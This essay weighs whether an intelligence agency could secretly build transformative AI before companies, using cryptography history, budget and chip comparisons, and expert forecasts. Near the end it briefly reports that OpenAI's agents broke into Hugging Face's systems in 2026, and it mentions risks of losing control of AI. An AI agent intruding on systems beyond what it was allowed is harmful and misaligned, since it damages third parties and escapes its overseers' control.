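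Skipjack is a cleaner test because the NSA designed it alone. The agency kept the cipher secret until 1998, and within months of its release, academics in Israel had found an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds that was slightly faster than trying every key. An agency with a large lead over those academics would presumably have left a larger safety margin. But the attack didn't work on all 32 rounds, so the NSA's designers may have calculated exactly how many rounds the cipher needed. One cipher isn't enough evidence to tell whether they did or were just lucky.

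Quantum computing is the most similar of these cases to AI, since progress takes expensive equipment and years of experiments. A large enough quantum computer could factor the numbers that RSA relies on. In 2014 the *Washington Post* reported on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that described a research programme called "Penetrating Hard Targets". According to the cr.yp.to blog, the programme cost $80 million a year and included work towards a quantum computer that could break codes. The *Post*'s reporters found no sign in the documents that the NSA was closer to success than public laboratories. So the agency had no visible lead in the one known case where being ahead meant building something difficult, although the documents are more than a decade old and described only one of several programmes that the US government funded.

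The same leak suggests that the NSA often preferred to get around codes rather than break them. It spent more than $250 million a year on influencing companies to make their products exploitable, about three times the budget of Penetrating Hard Targets. Dual EC, a standard for generating random numbers, was probably one result. Its two published constants could have a hidden mathematical relationship that would let anyone who knew it predict the output. Academics showed in 2006 that the output was detectably biased, and in 2007 two researchers pointed out the possible back door. Here too, the agency's advantage was probably a secret it had planted, and outsiders worked out within a few years how the back door could work.

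### What made a secret lead possible

The agencies had few competitors. Johnson (1998) wrote in the internal NSA history, *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, that in the field's early days "only governments could marshal the resources necessary to do the job seriously." There was little commercial demand until banks wanted to secure cash machines. Staff at the US cryptologic agencies peaked at 93,067 in 1969 (quoted in *Another Recently Released NSA Document*, Schneier on Security). The agencies' lead shrank when academics and companies entered the field. As early as 1979, a panel that reviewed part of the NSA's codebreaking warned that public cryptography was producing technology previously available only to specialists.

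The NSA tried to keep the field small. In 1977 one of its employees wrote to the main engineering society in the field, suggesting that researchers might need government approval before publishing. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then had a law drafted that would have let a new board restrict sensitive work for up to five years, with prison for violators. Johnson describes the draft as "basically dead on arrival". Inman got voluntary review of papers instead, and the reviewers asked for very few changes. By the 1990s some of the most important advances came from Israel and Japan, where an American law would have had no force.

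The work also suited small groups. Three people wrote the GCHQ reports on public-key cryptography. They needed little equipment, and a mathematician could check on paper that Cocks's method worked. A secret is much easier to keep among three people than among thousands. According to Johnson, the Bauded Signals Upgrade, a large NSA project that began in the late 1970s, also started with three people but grew so much that security became "a nightmare". Its manager had to let in staff from two congressional committees.

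Finally, agencies could build on public research while keeping their own discoveries secret. "We read what you publish, but we do not publish what we study," Snow told the panel. Diffie added that intercepting real communications raises a range of problems that outsiders can't legally work on. Agencies could therefore also learn from problems that nobody else had.

Most of this is missing in modern AI. Thousands of people work on frontier systems outside government, and the commercial rewards are enormous. Leading companies recruit openly from around the world, while an agency has to find people who can get a security clearance and are willing to stop working publicly in their field. Training a leading model takes a data center full of specialised chips. Engineers can seldom tell on paper whether a new training method works. They have to try it, often many times, and a method that helps a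 small model may do nothing for a large one. An agency without the computers for those experiments would find it hard to know whether it had made a breakthrough.

As in cryptography, an agency can read every published AI paper and run every open model while keeping its own results secret. But companies can do this too, and they now keep many of their best methods secret. An agency that relied on published work would have the same papers as OpenAI but far less practical experience. It might still lead in a narrow area where it has unique data, such as interpreting intercepted signals.

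Even the person who claimed a 20 to 30 year lead in cryptography did not extend that claim to AI. When another participant asked whether the NSA should therefore be close to AGI, this person replied that there was no reason to believe so, because the agency had mainly recruited pure mathematicians and AI needs people with engineering and programming skills.

AI could change these conditions. If AI systems take over most AI research, a secret project would need fewer people, so it would be easier to staff and hide. It would still need chips, probably a very large number, to run its artificial researchers and their experiments. A few people with a modest cluster could also find a better algorithm, as a few people once found a better cipher. A secret lead from such an algorithm is quite conceivable, but nothing in the cryptographic record suggests that an agency is more likely to achieve it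 than a company.

### Leads that nobody outside knows about

All the cases above come from results that somebody declassified, leaked or left behind in malware. A lead also can't be measured until outsiders have caught up. If the NSA found a method in 1990 that nobody else has found yet, its lead is already 36 years, and the case is missing from the table. The record therefore shows that leads of several years have happened, but not how long a lead can be.

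The known cases leave out any success that is still worth hiding, but they probably also overrepresent successes relative to failures, because agencies have some choice over what they release. When a director of GCHQ gave a speech at MIT on back doors in encryption, he published two of Ellis's papers from 1970 to accompany it. The Aperiodical suggested that he may have wanted to reaffirm GCHQ's credentials. An agency has less reason to publish the papers of a team that failed to solve a problem in ten years and then read the solution in a journal.

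Two hints suggest that the NSA may have had a hidden lead in elliptic-curve cryptography, though neither can be checked. Leichter (2008), in *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community?*, recalled a specialist in algebraic geometry who left academia for the NSA around 1975. That field includes elliptic curves, which no one outside the secret agencies proposed using in cryptography until 1985. He may have been working on this, or the agency may just have wanted a good mathematician. Schneier (2013), in *The NSA's Cryptographic Capabilities*, thought it reasonable to assume that the agency had techniques for attacking elliptic curves that academics lacked, partly because it was encouraging people to use the curves.

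Official statements are a poor guide to what an agency can do, because an agency that wants others to keep using a weak code has good reason to understate its abilities. In 1997, after volunteers had used 78,000 computers for 96 days to break one DES message, the NSA's deputy director told Congress that there was no "brute force solution" for law enforcement. The next year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine that could break a DES message in days. It cost $250,000, which the NSA could surely have afforded.

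The delay before secrets come out matters most for AI. If an agency made a discovery in 2015 and took as long as GCHQ to admit it, outsiders would hear about it in 2042. They therefore know very little about what agencies have achieved since neural networks came to dominate AI. They can, however, look for equipment. A proof may leave no trace outside the building where someone wrote it, but a large training run needs chips that a manufacturer has to supply and about as much electricity as a town. A secret project to train something bigger than the companies' best models should therefore be considerably easier to spot than a secret insight into how to train AI, which would be as hard to rule out as a secret attack on elliptic curves.

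## Agencies and companies compared in money, chips and researchers

Porter compared the NSA with a small nonprofit, which had far less money than almost any arm of the US government. The NSA's competitors now include some of the largest companies in the world, so premise 2, that agencies have more money and talent than anyone else, needs checking against them.

### Budgets

The United States funds intelligence through two programmes. The National Intelligence Program funds all of the CIA but only the NSA's strategic work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Military Intelligence Program funds intelligence that supports military operations. Together they received $109 billion for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. Congress gave the first $78.1 billion, according to Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) figures reported in ExecutiveGov's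 *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. The second received $30.9 billion, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget*.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on data centers, chips and other capital in 2026, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. That is nearly seven times the combined budget of all US intelligence agencies, and each of the four companies plans to spend more than that budget by itself. Together they spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, plans to spend up to $88 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, although some of that is presumably for rockets.

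Neither side spends all of this on AI. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) cites analysts who count $207 billion of the four companies' third-quarter spending as AI-related. That is almost everything they spent, which seems too high, since Amazon also builds warehouses. Even if only half of the year's total went to AI, that would be more than three times the whole intelligence budget, and 15% would be enough to match it.

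Outsiders can't work out what share of the agencies' budget goes to AI. ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) gives a single total, and the office rules out any further disclosure of classified figures. The total covers satellites, spies, listening stations and the salaries of a very large workforce, so AI can get only part of it. The companies' capital spending, by contrast, doesn't include salaries.

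The last detailed budget figures come from documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The *Washington Post* reported from them in 2013 that the NSA received $10.8 billion of the $52.6 billion national intelligence programme. If its share is unchanged, it now receives about $16 billion from that programme, but this is a rough guess because priorities may have changed a lot in thirteen years.

| Source of money | Amount | How many times larger the four companies' capital spending is |
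|---|---|---|
| Both US intelligence programmes | $109 billion | 7 |
| National Intelligence Program | $78.1 billion | 9 |
| The NSA, if its share is the same as in 2013 | About $16 billion | 46 |
| Reported request for AI chips for the agencies | $9 billion | 81 |

These ratios exaggerate the companies' advantage because no single training project gets anything like $730 billion. The four companies are competing with one another, and they use a lot of their chips to serve customers. If Meta put a tenth of its capital into training its own models, it would spend about $14 billion, compared with the $11 billion the agencies would have if they pooled a tenth of their money for one project. The agencies could conceivably run a project on that scale, but they would have to take the money from work that generals and presidents rely on every day.

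The spending gap is unlikely to close soon. The agencies have asked for about $132 billion for fiscal 2027, a rise of 21%, mostly for the military programme. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that several banks expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027.

A market crash could change this, because the agencies, unlike the companies, don't need to please investors. Four of the five companies that Quiroz-Gutierrez covers spent more on capital in the third quarter than their operations brought in, and fears about AI spending helped wipe more than $1 trillion off the value of Nasdaq 100 companies in a day. Still, the four companies would have to cut their capital spending by 85% to match the intelligence budget.

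The wider US government could match the companies' capital spending if it bought hardly any ships, aircraft or munitions for a year, or if it raised taxes or borrowed. The Pentagon, now officially called the Department of War, requested $1.5 trillion for national defence in fiscal 2027, with AI and data infrastructure among the president's priorities, according to the department's *Honorable Jay Hurst and Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney Hold Press Briefing*. More than $750 billion of this would go on developing and buying weapons and other equipment. The president and Congress would have to decide that AI mattered enough to redirect this money or raise more. Premise 2 is false of intelligence agencies on their present budgets, though it might be true of a government determined to outspend everyone.

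### The agencies' chip shortage

The clearest public evidence about the agencies' computing power is a report that they have too little. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article from May, describes a secret request for $9 billion, partly for data centers that can run Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. These chips need a lot of electricity and liquid cooling, and the agencies had not budgeted enough in earlier years for suitable buildings. The shortage kept the CIA, the NSA and other agencies from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks.

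An agency that was secretly ahead in AI would presumably not have run short of chips. It might have reserved a separate stock for a secret project and left the rest of its staff short, but it would be strange to deprive its own analysts in this way. The report also describes agencies trying to run companies' models, and it mentions no plan to train a rival model.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion. At that price, the $9 billion would buy roughly 160 megawatts, about two and a half times the 65 megawatts planned for the Utah site that impressed Porter. But the four companies spend $9 billion on capital every four or five days.

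Money would not end the shortage quickly. The agencies mostly run classified AI models on networks that Amazon operates. These networks need their own buildings, cut off from the internet and under stricter security, so companies can't just move classified work into a commercial data center that has spare chips. Amazon announced in 2025 that it would spend $50 billion upgrading its cloud services for the government, more than five times the agencies' request. Even companies with the money can't always get machines on time. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

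Reports of the $9 billion request rest on unnamed current and former officials. The White House declined to discuss it, and a spokesman attacked "selectively sourced, unverified claims" without specifically denying the figure. As of May, Congress had not yet approved the money, though the administration was moving $800 million from other purposes to get some capacity sooner.

News aggregators have also carried a claim that the NSA is spending billions of dollars on testing companies' models, but this is weaker evidence than the chip report and is best treated as unconfirmed. The agency's deputy director wants "access to all the models", but ExecutiveGov's account of his remarks, *Tim Kosiba*, mentions no sum. Access is a real concern for the NSA, parts of which lost the use of an Anthropic model in June (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*).

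China does not publish a budget for its Ministry of State Security, so the same comparison can't be made there. When the *Times* published its report, US rules barred exports of Blackwell chips to China, so a Chinese agency would have had to smuggle them, rent them abroad or use other chips.

### Who could work on a secret project

Porter counted the NSA's mathematicians as an advantage, and mathematicians can learn machine learning. But people learn much of how to train a leading model by training the previous one, and nearly all the people who have done that work for companies.

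An agency would find it hard to hire leading AI researchers. The main US federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, although Congress has allowed intelligence agencies to pay some technical specialists more. In June 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta disputed parts of his account, but leading researchers can earn many times a government salary. Agencies have always paid less than companies, but they have still attracted brilliant people by offering public service and problems they could work on nowhere else. The appeal of unique problems is weaker in AI, because the most advanced systems are at the companies.

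Researchers at an agency would also need a security clearance. Investigators look into an applicant's finances, foreign contacts and past drug use, which can take months. With limited exceptions, applicants must be US citizens. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022 about 38% of the top AI researchers at US institutions had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in the United States. A degree is only a rough guide to birthplace, and some of these people are now citizens. Even so, a secret project that followed the normal rules would exclude many of the best candidates and lose others who have close family in China.

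A government could relax these rules in an emergency. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, relied on refugees from countries the United States was fighting and gave some of them access to its most sensitive work. It also admitted Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who passed its designs to the Soviet Union. An agency that wanted the best AI researchers would have to accept some of the same risk, or contract the work out to a company and clear only some of the company's staff.

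### What agencies are good at

People who doubt the agencies often argue that they excel only at tasks whose success is easy to see. A manager who knows no mathematics can tell when codebreakers have solved a cipher, because the message becomes readable, and can see whether a satellite has photographed a missile site. An analyst's forecast of a foreign government's plans is much harder to judge, and the US agencies made a serious error in 2002 when they concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Without clear feedback, a large bureaucracy can reward people for sounding confident or agreeing with their superiors.

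Defenders reply that outsiders underrate the agencies' best parts. The public hears about failures, often through official inquiries, while successes can stay secret for decades. Small groups can also be much better than the organisation around them, like the three GCHQ employees who worked out public-key cryptography. The agencies' successes include hardware as well as theory. In 2012 the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, gave NASA two telescopes that it had in storage and no longer needed, each with a main mirror as large as the Hubble Space Telescope's.

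Both views are probably right about different things. The telescopes show that agencies can lead in expensive engineering, though contractors built them and no company had a commercial reason to build anything similar. The NSA did less well with Trailblazer, a project to modernise how it sorted intercepted communications. It started the project around 2002 and abandoned it a few years later, after spending more than $1 billion by most estimates. Trailblazer is a closer precedent for AI than a telescope is, because it was a large software project at a time when private firms were getting very good at handling huge amounts of data.

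Some kinds of success in AI are easy to see. A model either solves a set of mathematics problems or it doesn't, so an agency could set targets for its engineers and know whether they were meeting them. Safety is harder to judge, because a model that behaves well in tests may be trustworthy, or the tests may have missed the situations in which it would misbehave. If the doubters are right about agencies, an agency would be better at making a model more capable than at noticing that it was unsafe. Companies have the same problem, but outside researchers can test the models that companies release and embarrass them when something is wrong.

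### Whether a large project could stay secret

A secret project could be small. If 160 megawatts of chips went into publicly known classified data centers, outsiders would have little chance of telling whether the agencies were using them to run a company's model or to train their own. For example, journalists knew where the Utah data center was and roughly how much power it would use, but Porter could still wonder whether somebody inside was building AGI.

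A project on the scale of the leading companies would be much harder to hide. OpenAI and its partners planned a 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas. A similar site would cost around $66 billion by Huang's figures, or 60% of the annual budget for all US intelligence. An agency could spread the cost over several years or hide it in the Pentagon's budget, but a fair number of people in Congress would have to know. Nvidia would also have to supply several hundred thousand chips while other customers were complaining that they couldn't get enough.

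The site would use as much electricity as about a million American homes, so a utility would need to plan for it or the agency would have to build its own power station. Either way, foreign governments could detect the cooling equipment and heat from space. Private analysts such as Epoch AI also estimate the power of large data centers from satellite images and building permits. An agency might divide the work among several smaller sites, which would be somewhat slower, and hide each one behind an ordinary cloud company.

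Researchers who drop out of public view can also reveal a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing about nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin about it. If several hundred well-known AI researchers left their jobs and stopped posting online, their friends and rivals would notice within weeks. A gradual change would be easier to miss. Companies already keep much of their research secret, so a researcher who stops publishing has probably joined one.

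The Manhattan Project, the obvious counterexample, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and most Americans learned of it only when the first bomb fell on Japan. But wartime censorship helped hide it, and the Soviet Union still found out. The agencies have so far done worse at keeping their AI work secret. The *New York Times* reported their secret $9 billion chip request before Congress had approved the money.

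An intelligence agency could probably hide an AI project that was small by today's standards, but it probably could not hide one the size of a leading company's for long. To reach transformative AI first with a hidden project, it would need a method that used chips much more efficiently than the companies do.

### When a crash programme could work

An agency with no large project today might still start one later. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) asked when AGI would be close enough for a state to finish it with something like the Manhattan Project. They argued that this depends on how well researchers understand the remaining work. Early on, extra money does little because nobody knows what to build. At some point, researchers may understand the problem well enough to draw up a clear plan, and a government can then save years by funding the rest on a massive scale. Levin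 and Maas called the period after this point a "runway".

The atomic bomb fits this pattern. Before scientists discovered fission in 1938, no amount of money would have produced a bomb. By 1941 a British committee had concluded that one was feasible and estimated how much uranium it would need. The US Army took charge the next year, and the bomb was ready by 1945. By contrast, the government spent heavily on the "war on cancer" that President Nixon began in 1971 but didn't find a general cure, because scientists did not yet understand the disease well enough to plan one.

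Levin and Maas worried that if governments believed they had reached the runway, states that had been fairly relaxed about open research and international cooperation might quickly lose interest in both. They therefore proposed a research programme to estimate how near the field was to that point, the "roadmap to a roadmap" of their title.

It is unclear whether AI has reached the point where more money would be enough to make it transformative. Developers have known for some years that bigger models trained with more computing power tend to improve in fairly predictable ways, and companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on this approach. But developers can't tell from lower error in predicting text which model will be transformative. A government that paid for ten times as much computing power might get transformative AI, or might find that it needed several further advances.

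If the plan is already clear, the companies are in effect running the crash programme themselves. In their most expensive years, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4% of US economic output, which today would be roughly $125 billion a year. That is more than the intelligence budget, but only about a sixth of four companies' capital spending. A government could spend all $125 billion on one model, which might well be more than any single company's training budget, but it would start late and need a year or two to build data centers and recruit a team.

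A state that wants to overtake the companies by building its own system therefore has to start after the path to transformative AI is clear enough for money to help, but before the companies are too close to building it. This period may be short or may not exist. The most obvious alternative is to take over a company's staff and data centers, which would save most of the building time and make the agency's own shortage of chips much less important.

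### The Genesis Mission

The closest thing the United States has to a public crash programme is the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order requires the department to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its national laboratories and use them to train "scientific foundation models", large models for research in fields such as materials and fusion. It also calls for AI agents that can test hypotheses and automate parts of research. The department had 270 days to demonstrate a first working version on at least one scientific problem.

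The mission's published plans do not include training general-purpose frontier models. In December 2025, the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which already make such models. That month it also announced more than $320 million of investments for the mission, about as much as the four companies together now spend on capital in four hours.

In October 2025, the Department of Energy, Nvidia and Oracle announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Blackwell chips for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. It would probably draw about 200 megawatts, a sixth of the power planned for Abilene. A machine of that size could train a very capable general model if the government wanted one, and the national laboratories have long experience of classified work because some of them design nuclear weapons. But a project to train such a model would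 share Solstice with scientists who want to study batteries and plasmas, and the department that owns the laboratories is not an intelligence agency.

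## Historical base rates and expert forecasts

If the US government decides to lead an AI project, it could put the Department of Energy, the Pentagon or an intelligence agency in charge. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy asked its eleven workshop participants how likely a government-led project was to come first, and who in the government would control it. Their answers are probably the most careful public estimates relevant to premise 4, that an intelligence agency will build transformative AI first.

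### How the workshop ran

The organisers invited 26 of 82 candidates, and eleven took part: six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. According to *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, the experts had worked for the Pentagon, the CIA, IARPA, a national laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two major AI companies.

The workshop took three hours and followed a procedure called IDEA, for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate". Each participant first entered forecasts and reasons that nobody else could see. The organisers then revealed everyone's answers under pseudonyms, showed the group data on past inventions and opened a discussion. Afterwards, participants gave their final numbers. They didn't have to reach a consensus, and some large disagreements don't show in the averages.

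For the main question, participants assumed that someone in the United States would develop the first AIR-10, a system that makes leading research teams ten times faster, by the end of 2035. They then estimated the probability that a government-led project would build it, meaning that the government decides when development starts and stops and acquires the model. The estimates therefore exclude foreign developers. Someone who thought China had a 20% chance of developing AIR-10 first would have to cut the workshop's figures by about a fifth to get the overall chance for the US government.

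### What the participants expected

Participants gave a government-led project a 34% chance on average, with policy experts averaging 40% and forecasters 28%. The organisers also told participants to give an interval that they were 90% sure would contain the answer of a perfectly rational forecaster with all the available information. The average interval ran from 11% to 61%, so a typical participant thought better information might make a government-led project look very unlikely or more likely than not.

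| Form of government-led project | How it would work | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | The government coordinates two or more laboratories, public or private | 14% |
| Private contractor | One company willingly signs a contract to develop the system | 9% |
| Government laboratory | One government laboratory runs the project from start to finish | 4% |
| Nationalization | One company starts the project and a government laboratory finishes it | 4% |
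| Legal compulsion | The government forces one company to develop the system | 3% |

Participants who saw a case for a government-led project mostly cited national security. Three said such a project would become more likely if China seemed close to matching or overtaking the United States. One pointed to the government's long record of backing risky technologies, though it has done so less often since the Cold War.

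By contrast, four participants thought the government would rather support private companies than take over their work, because of pro-market principles or because it lacked the expertise. Four thought AIR-10 might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government had put a plan into effect. One expected companies to pass the AIR-10 threshold without officials paying attention. This is plausible because a system that speeds up AI research looks less alarming than one that can help design a weapon.

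Four participants thought the government would favour a consortium because it would not want to pick a winner among several strong companies. A consortium might also need only coordination, whereas Congress would have to approve enormous sums for most of the other forms. Rivalry between the companies could make a consortium hard to run. But the category covers any project with two or more laboratories, which made it more likely from the outset than the narrower categories.

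Nationalization and legal compulsion scored low mainly because participants thought the public and business lobbies would oppose them. That could change quickly in a crisis. Five of the eleven participants said legal compulsion would become more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced AI.

The estimate for a government laboratory is the most relevant to Porter's argument. Four participants thought these laboratories were too far behind in computing power, and especially in talent, to catch up in time. The agencies' later shortage of chips supports this view. One participant suggested that the government could get around this by banning AGI research at companies and then hiring the researchers who had lost their jobs.

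### From the government to an intelligence agency

The organisers also asked who would control a government-led project if there was one. Participants gave a 46% chance that it would be the Pentagon or an intelligence agency rather than a civilian department. Multiplying the two answers gives the chance that the armed forces or an intelligence agency leads the project that builds the first AIR-10:

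0.34 × 0.46 ≈ 16%

Multiplying the experts' average answers gives about 21% (0.40 × 0.53), and multiplying the forecasters' gives about 11% (0.28 × 0.40). These figures are approximate, because multiplying each person's answers first and then averaging could give a different result.

Porter's claim was about the NSA, but the 16% also covers the army, the navy and the rest of the Pentagon. Participants didn't divide the 16% among these agencies, but several of their reasons favour the armed forces. Three mentioned the Pentagon's large budget and the support it gets from both parties. Another mentioned its experience with cutting-edge research, such as through DARPA, its agency for speculative technology. Four said that a project meant to protect national security would probably go to a security agency, which applies equally to the NSA. If we assume, purely for illustration, that intelligence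 agencies account for a quarter of the 16%, their chance would be 4%.

An agency that built the system in its own laboratory would fall within the 4% for government laboratories. That figure also includes the Department of Energy's laboratories, which have more supercomputers than the Pentagon, and any company that the government nationalized before the project began. If the armed forces and intelligence agencies together accounted for 46% of the 4%, their combined share would be a little under 2%. An NSA project of the kind Porter imagined would be part of that share.

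Participants said a civilian department might win, partly because a Pentagon project might look bad and might exclude the foreign researchers the leading companies depend on.

These figures exclude cases where an agency acquires a finished AIR-10 or leads a later, more powerful project. Several participants said the government might care more about those later systems.

### What past inventions suggest

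A base rate is how often something happened in comparable past cases. Forecasters often start from a base rate and adjust it for what is special about the current case. The organisers had collected 35 American innovations, sorted them into five groups, or reference classes, and worked out how often a government-led project had produced them.

| Reference class | Share that were government-led | How AIR-10 resembles it |
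|---|---|---|
| Historically significant AI systems | 23% | It comes from the same field |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% | It would affect many industries |
| Dual-use technologies | 57% | It would have both beneficial and harmful uses |
| Ambitious science and engineering | 63% | Serious researchers are trying to build something very difficult |
| Megaprojects | 78% | It may be extremely expensive |

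The choice of class matters so much because AIR-10 fits all five. Someone who sees it as the next AI model starts at 23%, while someone who sees it as another Apollo programme starts at 78%. Both similarities are real, and no formula can settle which matters most.

The organisers built a tool that let participants choose how to weight the classes. It uses a regression to estimate how much each feature, such as high cost, raises or lowers the chance of government leadership, then predicts that chance for a technology with AIR-10's features. With equal weights it gives 59%, with a 90% interval from 21% to 88%. A plain average of the five shares would be 52%. Equal weights assume that the record of past AI systems is no more informative about AI than the record of megaprojects.

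The organisers counted a project as a megaproject if it cost more than 0.1% of US economic output. They suggested that governments led most megaprojects because no single private actor had that much money. Today 0.1% of US output is about $31 billion, and Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each plan to spend more than three times that on capital this year. The 78% figure for megaprojects therefore comes largely from a condition that no longer holds in AI, and it probably deserves less weight than the figures for the other classes.

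The record of past AI systems is a better guide to who does this kind of work, but it includes only models with more than 1,000 citations. A secret agency system would have had none, so the 23% doesn't measure how often agencies have built important AI in secret. The samples are also tiny. With 35 innovations spread over five classes, relabelling one can move the share for its class by ten points or more.

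Eight of the eleven participants raised their main forecast because of these data, mostly by small amounts, and megaprojects were the class they mentioned most often. Their initial forecasts explained about 90% of the variation in their final ones, so most of the disagreement remained after three hours of data and argument. The two participants with the lowest final forecasts did become less certain. One participant's interval widened from 2% to 16% at the start to 0% to 35% at the end.

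For military or intelligence control of a government-led project, a simple average of the classes gives 77%, compared with the participants' 46%. Participants never saw this figure because the organisers had not done the analysis before the workshop. Multiplying the 77% by the tool's 59% would give the armed forces and the agencies about 45%, nearly three times the workshop's 16%. Someone who gives more weight to the historical record than the participants did could be far more sympathetic to Porter. But the participants had good reason to discount that record, since in most of these cases the government was not trying to overtake several rich companies that had already spent years on the same goal.

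### A second study of the same history

Another researcher counted how many important innovations between 1886 and 2023 the US government had controlled, meaning that it could take at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment. The answer was 7.7 out of 27.5, or 28%. (The fractions come from innovations whose developers shared control in various ways.)

The researcher then looked for circumstances in which government control was more common. During the world wars and the Cold War the rate was 35%, compared with 19% in peacetime. This mostly compares 1914 to 1991 with all other years, so something else about the period could explain the difference, though many of the government's wartime innovations were explicitly linked to the conflict. For projects that would cost more than $1 billion today, after adjusting for the size of the economy, the rate was 38% (three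 of eight), compared with 24% for cheaper ones. The researcher also counted each expensive project three times, on the grounds that AGI will probably be expensive, but this raised the overall rate only to 31%.

One critic objected that the researcher had labelled the US government as having no control over the aeroplane, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman all built aircraft for the government during the Second World War. The researcher had also given the government no control over the decoding of the human genome, although it had started the Human Genome Project, paid for much of it and directed it. The researcher replied that the relevant inventors of the aeroplane were the Wright brothers, who had no government affiliation at the time. The critic answered that by that logic the government can't control AI either, because the people who invented neural networks did so decades ago with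 little government involvement.

The critic has a point, because a technology can have private inventors and still come under government control by the time it matters strategically. For AI, the later stage is probably the bigger concern. The researcher accepted that the labels were approximate but argued that mixing stages is reasonable, since nobody knows whether the crucial step towards AGI will be a scientific insight or a large increase in scale. Giving the government full control of both the aeroplane and the genome would raise the rate noticeably, from 28% to 35%, but government control would still be less common than the alternative.

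This study and the workshop's reference classes are not independent evidence. The researcher took the cases, and almost all the labels, from Bill Anderson-Samways, who wrote *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* with Oscar Delaney. The study's three categories (general-purpose, ambitious and dual-use technologies) are also three of the workshop's five classes. An error in the original labels could therefore affect both results.

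The workshop's shares for those three classes are much higher, at 40% to 63%, mainly because the workshop left out innovations that were not purely American. The other study kept some of them, including nanotechnology, and counted them against US control. The workshop's approach suits a question that assumes an American developer. The 28% is closer to the chance that the US government beats everyone, including foreign developers.

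The second study and the workshop also differ on who does the work. In the study, government employees finished nearly four fifths of the government-controlled innovations, and contractors finished the rest. Workshop participants assigned only 4 of their 34 percentage points to a government laboratory. Part of the gap comes from classification, because the study counted the Manhattan Project's scientists as government employees, while the workshop's organisers treated the project as a consortium. The rest probably reflects a real change, since the people who know how to train leading models now work for companies.

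### Newer forecasts and the events of 2026

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from volunteers, think a government is much less likely to be first. The workshop's organisers cited the site's 13% estimate for a government project on the question *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023). By July 2025, that estimate had risen to 15%, with 76% for a for-profit company.

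Metaculus has a similar question about AGI, *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021), on which forecasts have hardly moved. In October 2024, forecasters gave a 10% chance that a government project would develop the first AGI. Two years later they gave 11%, and on a companion question they gave an 87% chance that a for-profit company would.

The gap between 11% and the workshop's 34% is larger than it looks, because the Metaculus question covers every government in the world. But few people seem to have thought hard about the Metaculus question, which has 97 forecasters, while about 1,900 have predicted when the first general AI system will arrive. The answers are also slightly inconsistent. In December 2024, a version of Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* gave a "nationalized organization" 12%, more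 than a government project had received two months earlier, although a nationalized company would presumably be part of a government project. The workshop's participants had relevant experience and had to explain their reasons, so their estimate probably deserves more weight. But the estimates of the six professional forecasters among them were closer to Metaculus' than those of the policy experts were.

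People give higher odds that the government will take control of some AI company, whether or not that company comes first. In October 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) gave this a 20% chance before 2029. In March 2026, a betting market put the chance at 37% before 2030, according to PredictMarketCap, which copies market prices. These numbers aren't evidence for premise 4, since the government could take over a minor company or a single project.

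No later survey appears to have repeated the workshop's main question. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI and the Next Global Order* asks experts how much the nationalization of a leading AI company would change their expectations, but not how likely nationalization is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which forecasters estimated the chance that a major government would restrict the release of a model, which a government can do without leading any project.

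The workshop took place before the events of 2026, some of which would probably raise its estimate. Early in the year, the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic over the military use of AI. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the dispute brought into public view the question of when a government would decide that an AI company was too important to leave in private hands. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. One workshop participant had said that a sudden disaster might lead the government to nationalize a company. The break-in was far short of a disaster, but an event like it could make drastic action easier to defend.

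Security officials also seem to take advanced AI more seriously than Hanson expected in 2011. Between April and July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 national security practitioners and policymakers, many of them serving in the US government. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that most of them expect AGI-like systems within a few years. Over half put the risk of a catastrophe from losing control of AI at or above the level they consider acceptable. People with these beliefs have a motive to act, which was much less clear when the argument about the NSA began.

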